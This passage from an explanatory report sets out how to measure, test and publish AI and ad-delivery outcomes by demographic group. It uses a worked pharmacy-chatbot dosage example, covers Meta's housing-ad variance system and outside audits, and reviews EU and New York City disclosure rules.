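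In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance fell from above 10% without the system to below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. There was less room for improvement on gender, because variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

The method is partly circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on as their baseline, and those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But a separate check supports the result. Meta's estimates of how many people on the uploaded lists had accounts implied that the audience was 43% Black, compared with 42% in the baseline.

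Across all 36 pairs, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average with Meta's system on, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both groups compared saw less of it. Imana and colleagues call this *levelling down* because the gap narrows without anyone gaining. When they instead split the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, they generally reached more people in every group than with Meta's system. An ordinary advertiser usually doesn't know its audience's race, but Meta could split the budget using its own estimates of race.

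The system also had a much smaller effect on job and credit ads, for which Meta has no legal targets. Black users accounted for 60% to 65% of the views of the hair product ad with the system off, about 43% when the researchers labelled it as a housing ad, and 55% to 60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad. This comparison used only one ad, though the researchers repeated it with three audiences.

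Some of the weaknesses come from the settlement's choice of measure. It counts views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. It also gives equal weight to every ad above the minimum size. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views unbalanced. The published results can't rule this out, although Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta did it, and their sample contained political ads rather than housing ads.

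Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that the system covers race and gender but not disability, national origin or combinations of traits. Suppose the eligible audience is half Black and half White, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. If an ad gets 50 views from Black men and 50 from White women, its variance is zero for both race and gender, even though no Black women or White men have seen it.

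## Calculating and presenting results by group

Meta's variance reduces an ad's whole audience to one number per trait, so opposite gaps can cancel out. A table with a row for each group is harder to misread, as long as readers can also see how many cases each row covers.

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to know how often its app gives a wrong dose in each language. In three months the app received 60,000 dosage questions. The chain takes every twentieth question in each language, and pharmacists grade the 3,000 answers. Before anyone looks at the results, the chain writes down one hypothesis, that the app gives wrong doses more often in Spanish than in English.

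| Language | Dosage questions received | Answers graded | Wrong doses | Rate | 95% interval | Gap from the rest, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48,000 | 2,400 | 48 | 2.0% | 1.5% to 2.6% | −1.5 |
| Spanish | 6,000 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 2.3% to 6.9% | +1.9 |
| Chinese | 4,000 | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 1.4% to 6.4% | +0.8 |
| Vietnamese | 1,200 | 60 | 3 | 5.0% | 1.7% to 13.7% | +2.8 |
| Portuguese | 800 | 40 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% to 8.8% | −2.3 |
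| Everyone | 60,000 | 3,000 | 69 | 2.3% | 1.8% to 2.9% | |

The denominator is dosage questions, not all conversations. "The rest" means all the other languages combined. Comparing a group with the rest is better than comparing it with the overall rate, which includes the group itself. English is 1.5 points below the rest but only 0.3 points below the overall rate, mainly because it supplies 80% of the cases.

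The chain reports failure rates rather than success rates because 4% is obviously double 2%, while 96% and 98% look almost the same. Barocas and colleagues cite a warning from face recognition testing that readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100%. They also distinguish absolute gaps from relative ones. Giving both is best, since "twice as often" could describe a rise from 2% to 4% or from one in a million to two in a million.

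### How certain each rate is

The pharmacists graded only a sample, so each rate is an estimate. The interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with that estimate. If the chain drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Ali and colleagues used a formula called the score interval, or Wilson interval, for the share of Democrats among an ad's viewers. With *p* as the observed rate and *n* as the number of cases, the two limits are:

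[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The value of *z* sets the confidence level. It is 1.96 for 95% and 2.576 for the 99% level in the Facebook study. For the 12 wrong doses in 300 Spanish answers, *p* is 0.04 and the formula becomes:

(0.0464 ± 0.0231) ÷ 1.0128 = 0.023 and 0.069

The true rate in Spanish could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 2.3% to 6.9%.

The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and is unreliable for small groups. For Vietnamese it gives −0.5% to 10.5%, although a failure rate can't be negative. For Portuguese it gives 0% to 0%, but 40 good answers don't prove that the app never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested both formulas on simulated AI evaluations. Even with 100 cases, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5%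 of the time. The paper recommends the score interval or a simple Bayesian alternative.

Many evaluations have no intervals at all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found them "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests of language models.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If 100 customers asked three Spanish questions each, and the app failed each customer on either all three or none, the chain would effectively have 100 independent cases. Four failures in 100 give an interval of 1.6% to 9.8%, much wider than the one in the table. The chain could grade one question per customer or use a method that accounts for the grouping. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouped questions also produced unreliable intervals in small samples, where they favour a Bayesian model.

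The interval also doesn't account for grading errors. Suppose the chain used an AI grader instead of pharmacists, and it caught every wrong dose but also rejected 1% of correct answers in English and 3% in Spanish. If the true failure rate were 2% in both languages, the chain would measure 3.0% in English and 4.9% in Spanish. The grader's errors would cause the whole gap, and a larger sample would narrow the intervals without correcting those errors.

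*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents free software that corrects an AI grader's scores when people have graded only some of the same cases. According to the paper, high agreement between the AI and human graders doesn't justify treating the AI's scores as correct. To break results down by group, people need to check some cases in every group, because a grader that is accurate in English may not be accurate in Vietnamese.

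### Testing the gap between two groups

To test its hypothesis, the chain can use the same test as Ali and colleagues:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two groups' rates, *n₁* and *n₂* are their numbers of cases, and *p* is the rate for both groups together. Spanish and English have 60 failures in 2,700 cases, so *p* is 2.2%:

Z = 0.02 ÷ 0.0090 = 2.2

If the true rates were equal, Z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. The gap is therefore statistically significant at the 5% level, but not by the Facebook study's stricter threshold of 2.576.

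The intervals for Spanish and English overlap between 2.3% and 2.6%, but the two rates may still differ, which readers often miss. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), an earlier study of how Facebook's delivery system skews ads by gender and race, explains that intervals which don't overlap show a significant difference, but an overlap doesn't show that two rates are equal.

An interval for the gap itself is more useful than the test alone. One method combines the distances from each rate to its limits. The lower limit for the Spanish gap, in percentage points, is:

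2.0 − √((4.0 − 2.3)² + (2.6 − 2.0)²) = 0.2

The same method gives an upper limit of 4.9 points. The chain has fairly good evidence of a gap but hardly knows its size.

The test's approximation is poor when there are few failures, as in Vietnamese and Portuguese. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses a conventional test for large groups and a Bayesian one for small groups. The Bayesian test generates many sets of true rates compatible with the data and checks how often they differ in the same direction.

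### How many cases a comparison needs

A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which requires roughly this many cases in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| True failure rates | Cases needed per group | Expected failures in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 | 20 and 40 |
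| 2% and 3% | About 3,820 | 76 and 115 |
| 2% and 4% | About 1,140 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | About 235,000 | 24 and 47 |

In three of the rows, one group's failure rate is twice the other's. The number of cases varies enormously across these rows, but the number of failures hardly changes. To detect a doubling, researchers need about 20 to 25 failures in one group and twice as many in the other, so they must grade more cases when failures are rarer.

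Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.01% of all conversations in one group from 0.02% in another requires grading about 470,000 conversations in total. A narrower denominator can greatly reduce that number. Suppose the harm arises only in conversations about a topic such as self-harm, which make up one conversation in 1,000. The same rates are then 10% and 20% of the relevant conversations, and a developer would need to grade only about 200 of these per group, once software had picked them out. If the software finds them more reliably in one group than in another, it will distort the comparison.

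With 300 Spanish cases and 2,400 English ones, the pharmacy chain had only a little over a 50% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 2% and 4%. Grading more English answers would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. The chain should instead grade more of the 6,000 Spanish questions, then weight each language by the number of questions received when it calculates the overall rate.

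The app received only 800 questions in Portuguese, so the pharmacists can't grade more than that. If they graded all 800, they would know how often the app failed Portuguese speakers in those three months, but not its underlying failure rate, which is what matters for the next three. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a test and its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Evaluators often don't specify which one they are estimating.

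In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) recommends calculating the smallest gap that a test could detect for each group size. Gaps smaller than this fall in a "no-power zone", where failing to find a gap is almost meaningless. Ferrara also criticises fixed thresholds, such as treating every gap above a certain size as unfair. Such thresholds raise false alarms in small groups, where chance alone can produce a large gap, and miss smaller but real gaps in large groups.

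If a regulator merely requires developers to show no significant gap, the easiest way to pass would be to grade very few cases. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes measures that encourage developers to collect more data instead. A simple rule of this kind would require the upper limit of every group's interval to be below 5%. English would pass, but Portuguese, despite its perfect record, would not pass until the developer had graded at least 73 cases without a failure.

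### Many groups and combined traits

If the chain also tests each of the five languages against the rest, it raises the risk of a false discovery. With 20 independent comparisons and no true gaps, the chance of at least one statistically significant result at the 5% level is 64%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For five comparisons, a 5% level becomes 1% and the threshold for Z rises from 1.96 to 2.576. Z is 2.1 for Spanish against the rest and −2.2 for English against the rest, so both differences are significant without the correction but not with it. The results in *Discrimination through optimization* remained significant after this correction, but many real gaps would not, especially in small groups.

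The correction makes sense when someone searches through many groups, but not for a single hypothesis written down in advance. The chain can fairly report that it found a gap between Spanish and English in its planned test and nothing else conclusive in its search. It should also say how many comparisons it made, so readers can apply a stricter standard.

Combining traits shrinks groups even faster. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 of the women were aged 80 or over, and only six of those older women were Hispanic. Combining age, gender and race produced 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 patients.

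Herlihy and colleagues suggest testing whether a combined group does worse than its separate traits would predict. Suppose the app fails in 2% of cases for younger English speakers, 3% for older English speakers and 4% for younger Spanish speakers. If the effects of age and language add up, the rate for older Spanish speakers should be about 5%. A rate of 9% would suggest a problem specific to that group.

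They also warn against treating an inconclusive result as evidence that a model works equally well for everyone. In the diabetes data, they detected no differences between groups in how often the model missed patients who later returned to hospital, but they concluded only that the samples were too small.

### Reporting the worst-served group

Some reports summarise a breakdown by giving the rate for the worst-served group, or the gap between the worst and the best, so that a large group's results don't hide a small group's failures. But the highest and lowest rates tend to come from the smallest groups, because their rates vary most by chance. In the pharmacy's table, the gap between worst and best is 5 points, and comes from three failures in Vietnamese and none in Portuguese.

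Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), then at Twitter, studied such summaries in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. Every common summary of the differences between groups overstated them on average, and by more when the groups were smaller. A developer could therefore conclude that its model is less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands simply because there are more languages.

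Their solution is to measure how much the rates vary and then subtract the part that chance would produce:

corrected variance = observed variance between groups − average squared standard error

A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one group's rate. The five rates in the pharmacy's table have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, or about 1.2 after this correction. Even the corrected figure is rough because there are only five groups.

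Lum and colleagues also tried a version of the correction on a model that predicts people's incomes from US census data. The model had seemed to differ significantly by race and by age in how well it identified high earners, but after the correction they could no longer rule out that it did equally well for all groups. A report should still name the worst-served group, but it should include that group's number of cases and interval, and preferably the result should be checked on fresh cases first.

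### Borrowing strength across small groups

An estimate for a small group can also use information from the other groups, which statisticians call *borrowing strength*. The simplest method moves each group's rate towards the overall rate, and moves it further if the group is small:

adjusted rate = overall rate + w × (group's rate − overall rate)

w = variance of true rates ÷ (variance of true rates + group's squared standard error)

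If the true rates have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, *w* is about 0.28 for Vietnamese, and its estimated rate falls from 5.0% to about 3%. The estimate rises from 0% to 1.8% for Portuguese, falls from 4.0% to 3.4% for Spanish, and stays at 2.0% for English.

Herlihy and colleagues compared several such methods with separate estimates for each group. Three of the methods, including their own, were substantially more accurate than the separate estimates, and the improvement was largest in groups of 25 or fewer. A fourth produced narrow intervals that too often missed the true value. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also recommends using data from other groups to improve each group's estimate when sample sizes are uneven.

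But these methods assume that small groups resemble the others, and a breakdown may be meant to test that very assumption. In *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of educational tests, a method that borrowed heavily from other groups' data had an average error of 6.8 points in groups of three or fewer people, compared with 19.3 for a more cautious method. The study attributes this success largely to the test's setup, in which the groups really were similar. If the app's true failure rate in Vietnamese were 12%, an adjusted estimate of 3% would hide a serious problem. Adjusted rates are therefore good for deciding what to investigate next, but the published table should show the raw counts beside them.

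### Withholding small cells

If the chain withholds a small group's figures to protect privacy, it also has to withhold a second row or round the numbers. If it removed only the Portuguese row and published the other rows and the total, a reader could subtract to find that Portuguese had 40 cases and no failures.

Merging Vietnamese and Portuguese into "other languages" would give an unremarkable rate of 3%. Lum and colleagues point out that dropping small groups can further marginalise already marginalised people. Collecting data for a year at the same sampling rate would instead give about 240 Vietnamese and 160 Portuguese cases. If a group is still too small, its row should stay in the table with the reason for withholding the figures.

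### Comparing two versions on the same group mix

Suppose the chain installs a new version of the model just as it opens shops in Spanish-speaking areas. To keep the example simple, the rates below have no sampling error.

| | Old version, share of cases | Old version, failure rate | New version, share of cases | New version, failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 2.0% | 60% | 1.8% |
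| Spanish | 10% | 4.0% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Other languages | 10% | 3.0% | 10% | 2.7% |
| Overall, actual mix | | 2.3% | | 2.4% |
| Overall, old version's mix | | 2.3% | | 2.1% |

The new version is better in every row, but the overall rate rises because of Simpson's paradox. To remove the effect of the changing mix, the chain multiplies the new version's rates by the old version's shares:

(80% × 1.8%) + (10% × 3.6%) + (10% × 2.7%) = 2.1%

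The old mix shows how the new version would have worked for last quarter's customers. The new mix is more relevant to current customers, and gives 2.7% for the old version and 2.4% for the new one. Equal weights treat every language as equally important, but let the smallest and least certain groups affect the result the most.

The new version looks better under all three choices here. If it had improved in English and become worse in Spanish, which version looked better could depend on the mix, so the chain should choose the mix before it sees the results. It should also publish the overall rates for the actual mix, because rates for a fixed mix would not show whether the new version had driven users away.

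### Why equal rates can mislead

Even a precise comparison can lead to the wrong conclusion. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google, explain two reasons in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. ("Disaggregated" means broken down by group.)

The first applies even if the data represent the population perfectly. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The available information separates patients into a lower-risk type, of whom 5% return, and a higher-risk type, of whom 40% return. Most patients of each type don't return, so the most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "no" for everyone. That prediction is wrong for 5% of lower-risk patients and 40% of higher-risk patients.

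If 10% of group A and 40% of group B are higher-risk, the best possible error rates are 8.5% for A and 19% for B. The gap doesn't mean that the model is worse for group B. Equal rates would be a bad sign, because a model that was wrong 19% of the time in both groups would be making avoidable mistakes in group A. The gap may still reflect an injustice, such as poor housing or medical care that puts more of group B at high risk, but a better prediction model wouldn't remove the gap.

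The second reason is selection bias, where the way cases are selected distorts the comparison. Suppose the app's true failure rate is 2% in English and 4% in Spanish, and the chain grades only conversations whose users consent. Out of 1,000 Spanish conversations, 40 are failures. If half of the Spanish speakers who get a wrong dose stop using the app before the chain asks for consent, 980 conversations remain, and 20 of them are failures. The measured Spanish rate is then about 2%, so the gap with English disappears from the data.

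According to Pfohl and colleagues, the damage depends on how cases were selected. If selection depended only on the person's group, or only on information the model already uses, the best predictor for each group in the data is also the best for that group in the full population. If selection depended on the outcome together with either of these, the model can look sound in the data but be wrong to different degrees for different groups in the full population. Evaluators can't detect this from the data alone, so they need outside knowledge of how cases entered the sample.

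They recommend keeping the ordinary breakdown and adding to it:

- A diagram of the assumed causes, showing how group membership, the features of each case and the outcome are related, and what determined whether a case entered the data.
- A weighted comparison, which gives the groups the same mix of some relevant feature.
- A test of whether performance still depends on the group after this adjustment.

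The pharmacy could make a weighted comparison by separating adults' doses from children's.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' doses | 30 of 2,000 wrong (1.5%) | 3 of 150 wrong (2.0%) |
| Children's doses | 18 of 400 wrong (4.5%) | 9 of 150 wrong (6.0%) |
| All doses | 48 of 2,400 wrong (2.0%) | 12 of 300 wrong (4.0%) |

Half of the Spanish questions are about children, compared with a sixth of the English ones. If half of the English questions were also about children, the English failure rate would be (50% × 1.5%) + (50% × 4.5%) = 3.0%. The difference in questions therefore accounts for one point of the two-point gap. The other point could easily be due to chance, because there were so few Spanish failures.

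Pfohl and colleagues do a similar calculation but compare each group with the whole population, after weighting the population to match that group. They avoid weighting a small group to match the population because a few unusual cases could then dominate the result.

They tried the method on California census data. When they predicted who earned more than $50,000, characteristics such as education and occupation explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups. When they predicted who had public health insurance, the available characteristics generally didn't explain the difference.

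A weighted comparison can also make a bad model look better than it is, as the paper acknowledges. It attributes part of the Spanish gap to children's doses, but the model may get those doses wrong only because the developer trained it poorly on them. The chain should therefore publish both the adjusted gap and the ordinary one. The paper's theory concerns models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy. The warning about selection bias applies most directly, since a company rarely grades a perfectly representative sample of conversations.

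### What the published table must state

A reader can check a table of results by group only if the company states:

1. the product, model version, system prompt and safeguards it tested, and the dates of the conversations
2. the denominator, how many cases it received and graded, how it chose them, and which users or conversations it excluded
3. what counts as a failure, who or what graded the answers, and how often the grader was wrong in each group
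4. how it defined the groups and assigned people or cases to them, with an estimate of the labelling errors
5. the number of cases, failures, rate and interval for every group, with the confidence level and formula, and the number of different people if some contributed several cases
6. the overall rate, each group's share of real use, and any weights
7. each gap in percentage points and as a ratio, with an interval and the comparison group
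8. which comparisons it planned in advance, how many it made in total, and any correction for the number
9. the smallest gap it could reliably have detected for each group
10. which groups it merged or withheld, and why
11. which rates it adjusted by borrowing strength or matching the mix of cases, with the unadjusted figures beside them
12. for a comparison of two versions, the fixed group mix, when it chose that mix, and the overall rates for the actual mix

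## How outsiders can check a developer's report

A published table can include everything on this list and still be wrong, because the company that made it also drew the sample and graded the answers. Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot gave wrong doses in 2.0% of its answers to native English speakers and 2.1% of its answers to native Spanish speakers. To check these figures, a regulator could send the chatbot its own prompts, ask a pharmacy chain that uses the same model for its own figures, or have an independent evaluator go through the developer's records.

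### Matched prompts

In a matched-prompt audit, someone sends a model the same request twice and changes only the description of the user. Gupta and colleagues did this in September 2026, requesting the same programs for 18 descriptions of a developer. The regulator could send 1,000 difficult dosage questions in English, once from a user who says her first language is English and once from a user who says hers is Spanish. Suppose pharmacists grade the answers and get these results.

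| Result | Pairs of answers |
|---|---|
| Both right | 910 |
| Only the Spanish speaker's answer wrong | 40 |
| Only the English speaker's answer wrong | 20 |
| Both wrong | 30 |

The model fails the Spanish speaker on 7% of the questions and the English speaker on 5%. The ordinary test for two separate groups gives a Z of 1.9, just short of significance at the 5% level. But the two sets of answers aren't separate, because they cover the same questions. The regulator can therefore use *McNemar's test*, which ignores the 940 pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong:

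Z = (40 − 20) ÷ √(40 + 20) = 2.6

The gap is now statistically significant because pairing removes the effect of some questions being harder than others. Some of the 60 mismatches, including the 20 that went the other way, may be due to chance, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Counting all 60 as unfair treatment would therefore exaggerate the problem.

This would be good evidence that the model reacts to a user's stated first language. A table of real conversations can't show that as clearly, because real groups also ask different questions. But the audit result wouldn't prove the developer's 2.1% wrong, because the regulator chose hard questions and few people mention their first language before asking about ibuprofen. Finding no gap wouldn't prove that the chatbot serves Spanish speakers equally well either, because the audit leaves out any differences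 in how they phrase their questions.

Outsiders also often test a model through a programming interface, without the stored memories, instructions and filters of the finished product. They may know too little about someone else's test to rerun it. In their 2026 audit of published results, Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

### A deployer's own figures

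The pharmacy chain has its customers' questions, the answers and perhaps each customer's preferred language, so it can produce a breakdown without the developer's help. Its figures would include failures caused by the chain's instructions and documents. Those failures would not appear in the developer's table or in an audit of the bare model. If a gap disappears when the chain reruns the stored questions without its instructions, the instructions are the likely cause.

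The pharmacy chain can't tell from its own traffic whether the developer's table is right. If it finds wrong doses in 4% of answers to Spanish speakers, the developer's figure of 2.1% could still be right, because the chain's customers may ask more about children's doses. A regulator would learn more by collecting figures from several deployers. If ten pharmacy chains all found a gap and the developer reported almost none, differences between customers would be a less convincing explanation. The regulator would also have to allow for the chains' own reasons to keep bad results quiet.

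Published breakdowns of outcomes by group are hard to find from companies that deploy chatbots. The clearest examples come from hiring software, because New York City requires employers to publish them. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as making employers account for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers".

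### An evaluator with access to the records

An evaluator who can see the developer's logs can check the steps that produced the table. Suppose the developer's AI grader marked 21 of 1,000 answers to Spanish speakers as wrong. The evaluator has pharmacists regrade 200 of the 979 answers that passed, and they find wrong doses in 4 (2%). At that rate, about 20 of all 979 would be wrong, which would raise the failure rate from 2.1% to 4.1%. Because the pharmacists found only 4 errors, the failure rate could plausibly be from 2.9% to 7.0%. To compare the two groups, they would have to regrade English speakers' answers too, since the grader may have missed just as many errors there.

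The evaluator needs to draw the sample from the raw logs, not from totals that the developer supplies. The weakness of Guidehouse's check on Meta's housing ads was that it relied on Meta's totals. Access to unpublished results also matters, because the evaluator could then find any languages that the developer tested but left out of its table.

Even an evaluator with full access can't check everything. The developer may have deleted some conversations, or promised business customers not to store theirs. The logs may contain a wrong dose but no record of whether anyone took it. The developer may also not have run some of the tests whose results the evaluator needs.

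For ads, Meta allowed something close to this kind of access in Allcott and colleagues' 2026 study of the 2020 US election. No AI developer seems to have published a comparable study of how often its model fails different groups of users.

### What public ad archives allow

Anyone can search a public ad archive without the platform's permission, but in other respects the archive is a weaker check than an evaluator's access to logs.

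| Check | Covers real users | Isolates the effect of the user's group | Needs the company's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | No | Yes, for traits stated in the prompt | No, if the model is publicly available |
| Deployer's breakdown | Yes, its own customers | Only with further tests | Depends on the contract |
| Evaluator with access to logs | Yes, if the developer kept the records | Only with further tests | Yes, unless a law requires access |
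| Public ad archive | Yes | No | No |

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep every ad they show, political or not, in an archive until a year after it last appeared. According to the legal text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*, each record must include the ad, who paid for it, when it ran, the main criteria for targeting or excluding people, and how many people it reached in total. If the advertiser targeted particular groups, the platform must also give the numbers reached in each EU country.

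The archive reports by group, but the groups are countries, so it wouldn't have revealed the skew in the Sanders and Trump ads. If a German party targeted all adults and the platform showed the ad mostly to the party's supporters, the archive would contain only one number for Germany.

The European Union's regulation on political advertising requires more detail. For each ad, the public must be able to see the amount paid, the groups targeted, the kinds of personal data used, whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the ad and, where technically feasible, the number of views. An EU-wide public archive must keep these records for seven years after an ad last appears. Journalists, approved researchers, civil society groups, election observers and political actors can also request the information, and companies normally have a month to reply.

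The regulation also restricts ad delivery. A company may use personal data to target or deliver a political ad only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person separately agreed to its use for political advertising. The company may not profile people using sensitive data, which include political opinions. In principle, this bars an ad auction from using predictions of people's politics to decide who sees an ad. But the regulation doesn't require a count of viewers by political leaning, so if a platform used a seemingly neutral trait that correlated with party, the archive wouldn't show the resulting skew.

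The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Meta stopped delivering political ads in the EU four days earlier, blaming "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. It argued that the limits on targeting and delivery would make ads less relevant, and that even if it redesigned its product, it would not know whether regulators would accept the changes.

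As a result, these detailed reporting rules produce no records of new political ads on Facebook or Instagram. Much of Meta's complaint concerned the limits on targeting and delivery, so its withdrawal doesn't show that disclosure alone drives companies away. Lawmakers who mainly want a breakdown of viewers could require it separately from such limits.

An archive of political ads will also be incomplete if the process for recognising them misses some. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* describes an audit of 33.8 million Facebook ads that ran between July 2020 and February 2021. The researchers examined Facebook's decisions on ads that advertisers hadn't declared as political but that either Facebook or the researchers considered political. Facebook was wrong about 83% of these ads. It missed 62% and wrongly labelled the other 21% as political. The 83% excludes ads that advertisers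 declared themselves, so it isn't Facebook's error rate for all political ads.

Facebook's performance also varied by country. In Malaysia, it missed as many as 45% of the ads from obviously political pages. Once a missed ad stopped running, it disappeared from the public archive. The Digital Services Act reduces this problem by requiring platforms to keep every ad, whether or not anyone recognised it as political.

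AI developers can't put private conversations in a public archive. They could archive the result for every test item, as Burnell and his colleagues recommended, but that would cover only the tests.

### The EU's duty to report performance by group

The EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a "high-risk" AI system to give instructions to the businesses that deploy it. High-risk systems include many used for hiring and credit scoring, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under *Article 13* of the Act, the instructions must include the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific groups on whom the supplier intends it to be used.

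This is close to a legal duty to report outcomes by group, but the supplier initially decides when a breakdown is appropriate, and the figures can come from tests instead of real use. The figures go to deployers, who don't have to pass them on to the job applicants or borrowers affected. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT usually isn't a high-risk system, so the duty wouldn't cover most of its use.

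The duty doesn't apply to anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In 2031, a private employer could therefore be using a hiring tool whose supplier never had to report its performance by group.

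The same regulation gives more companies a legal basis for measuring gaps. EU law tightly restricts the use of data about race, health, religion and political opinions. The AI Act already allowed suppliers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The new rule extends this to deployers and to the developers of other AI systems and models. A company may use the data only if it cannot detect and correct bias with other data, including anonymised or artificial data. It must also restrict access, record why it needs the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

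OpenAI could therefore use data on political opinions to compare how ChatGPT treats liberals and conservatives in the EU, if it met all these conditions. But the extended rule does not require this comparison.

One of the conditions is that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data, so a developer probably couldn't give an evaluator records that include each user's race or politics. The developer could share totals, or let the evaluator regrade answers with those labels removed.

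Regulators have stronger powers. The EU's AI Office can order access to the systems it supervises, inspect premises, copy records and appoint independent auditors, according to the EU's text. Public bodies that enforce equality law can request documents through the national authorities that supervise AI products. Regulators could use these powers to find an unpublished breakdown of outcomes by group, but document requests help only if the company made one.

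### Codes and laws for the largest models

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the category that includes GPT and Claude. Developers that sign it document any steps they took to address bias in their training data, but they don't have to report results by user group. The code's safety chapter deals mainly with severe risks such as help with biological weapons.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act don't require a breakdown by user group either. The California law requires a developer to list the languages a new model supports, but not to report how well the model works in each one.

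### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City already requires some companies to publish results by group. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. Employers can't use such a tool without a bias audit and the required notices (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). Mayuga (2025), the commissioner whose department enforces the law, testified that the audit must be no more than a year old and that employers must publish information about it.

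The main figure in the audit is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 40 of 160 women (25%), the impact ratio for women is 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83. The city's rules require ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. US employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

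*Disparate impact* is the legal term for this kind of difference in selection rates. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, points out that the audits measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender. They can't show whether the tool rejects older or disabled applicants more often, or whether it rejects good candidates more often in one group than in another.

For the study, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision, and employers largely decide whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is ignoring the law or has no such tool.

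Nearly all of the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may select men and women, and people of different races, at similar rates. But an employer with a ratio of 0.5 has a strong reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool, so the published audits probably aren't a representative sample.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article from an IT services company, reports that city staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. It also reports that the city had received just two complaints in two years.

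The lack of complaints isn't surprising, because a rejected applicant can't see how often the tool selected other people and so has little basis for a complaint. Complaints are therefore a poor way to enforce a law about differences between groups. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the state's recommendations. Their employer helps companies comply with the law, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

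A law for AI developers could avoid part of this problem by requiring the regulator to publish a list of the companies and products the law covers. Any company that claimed an exemption would have to give its reason publicly. Outsiders could then tell whether a company that hadn't published a report was required to.

### Objections from developers

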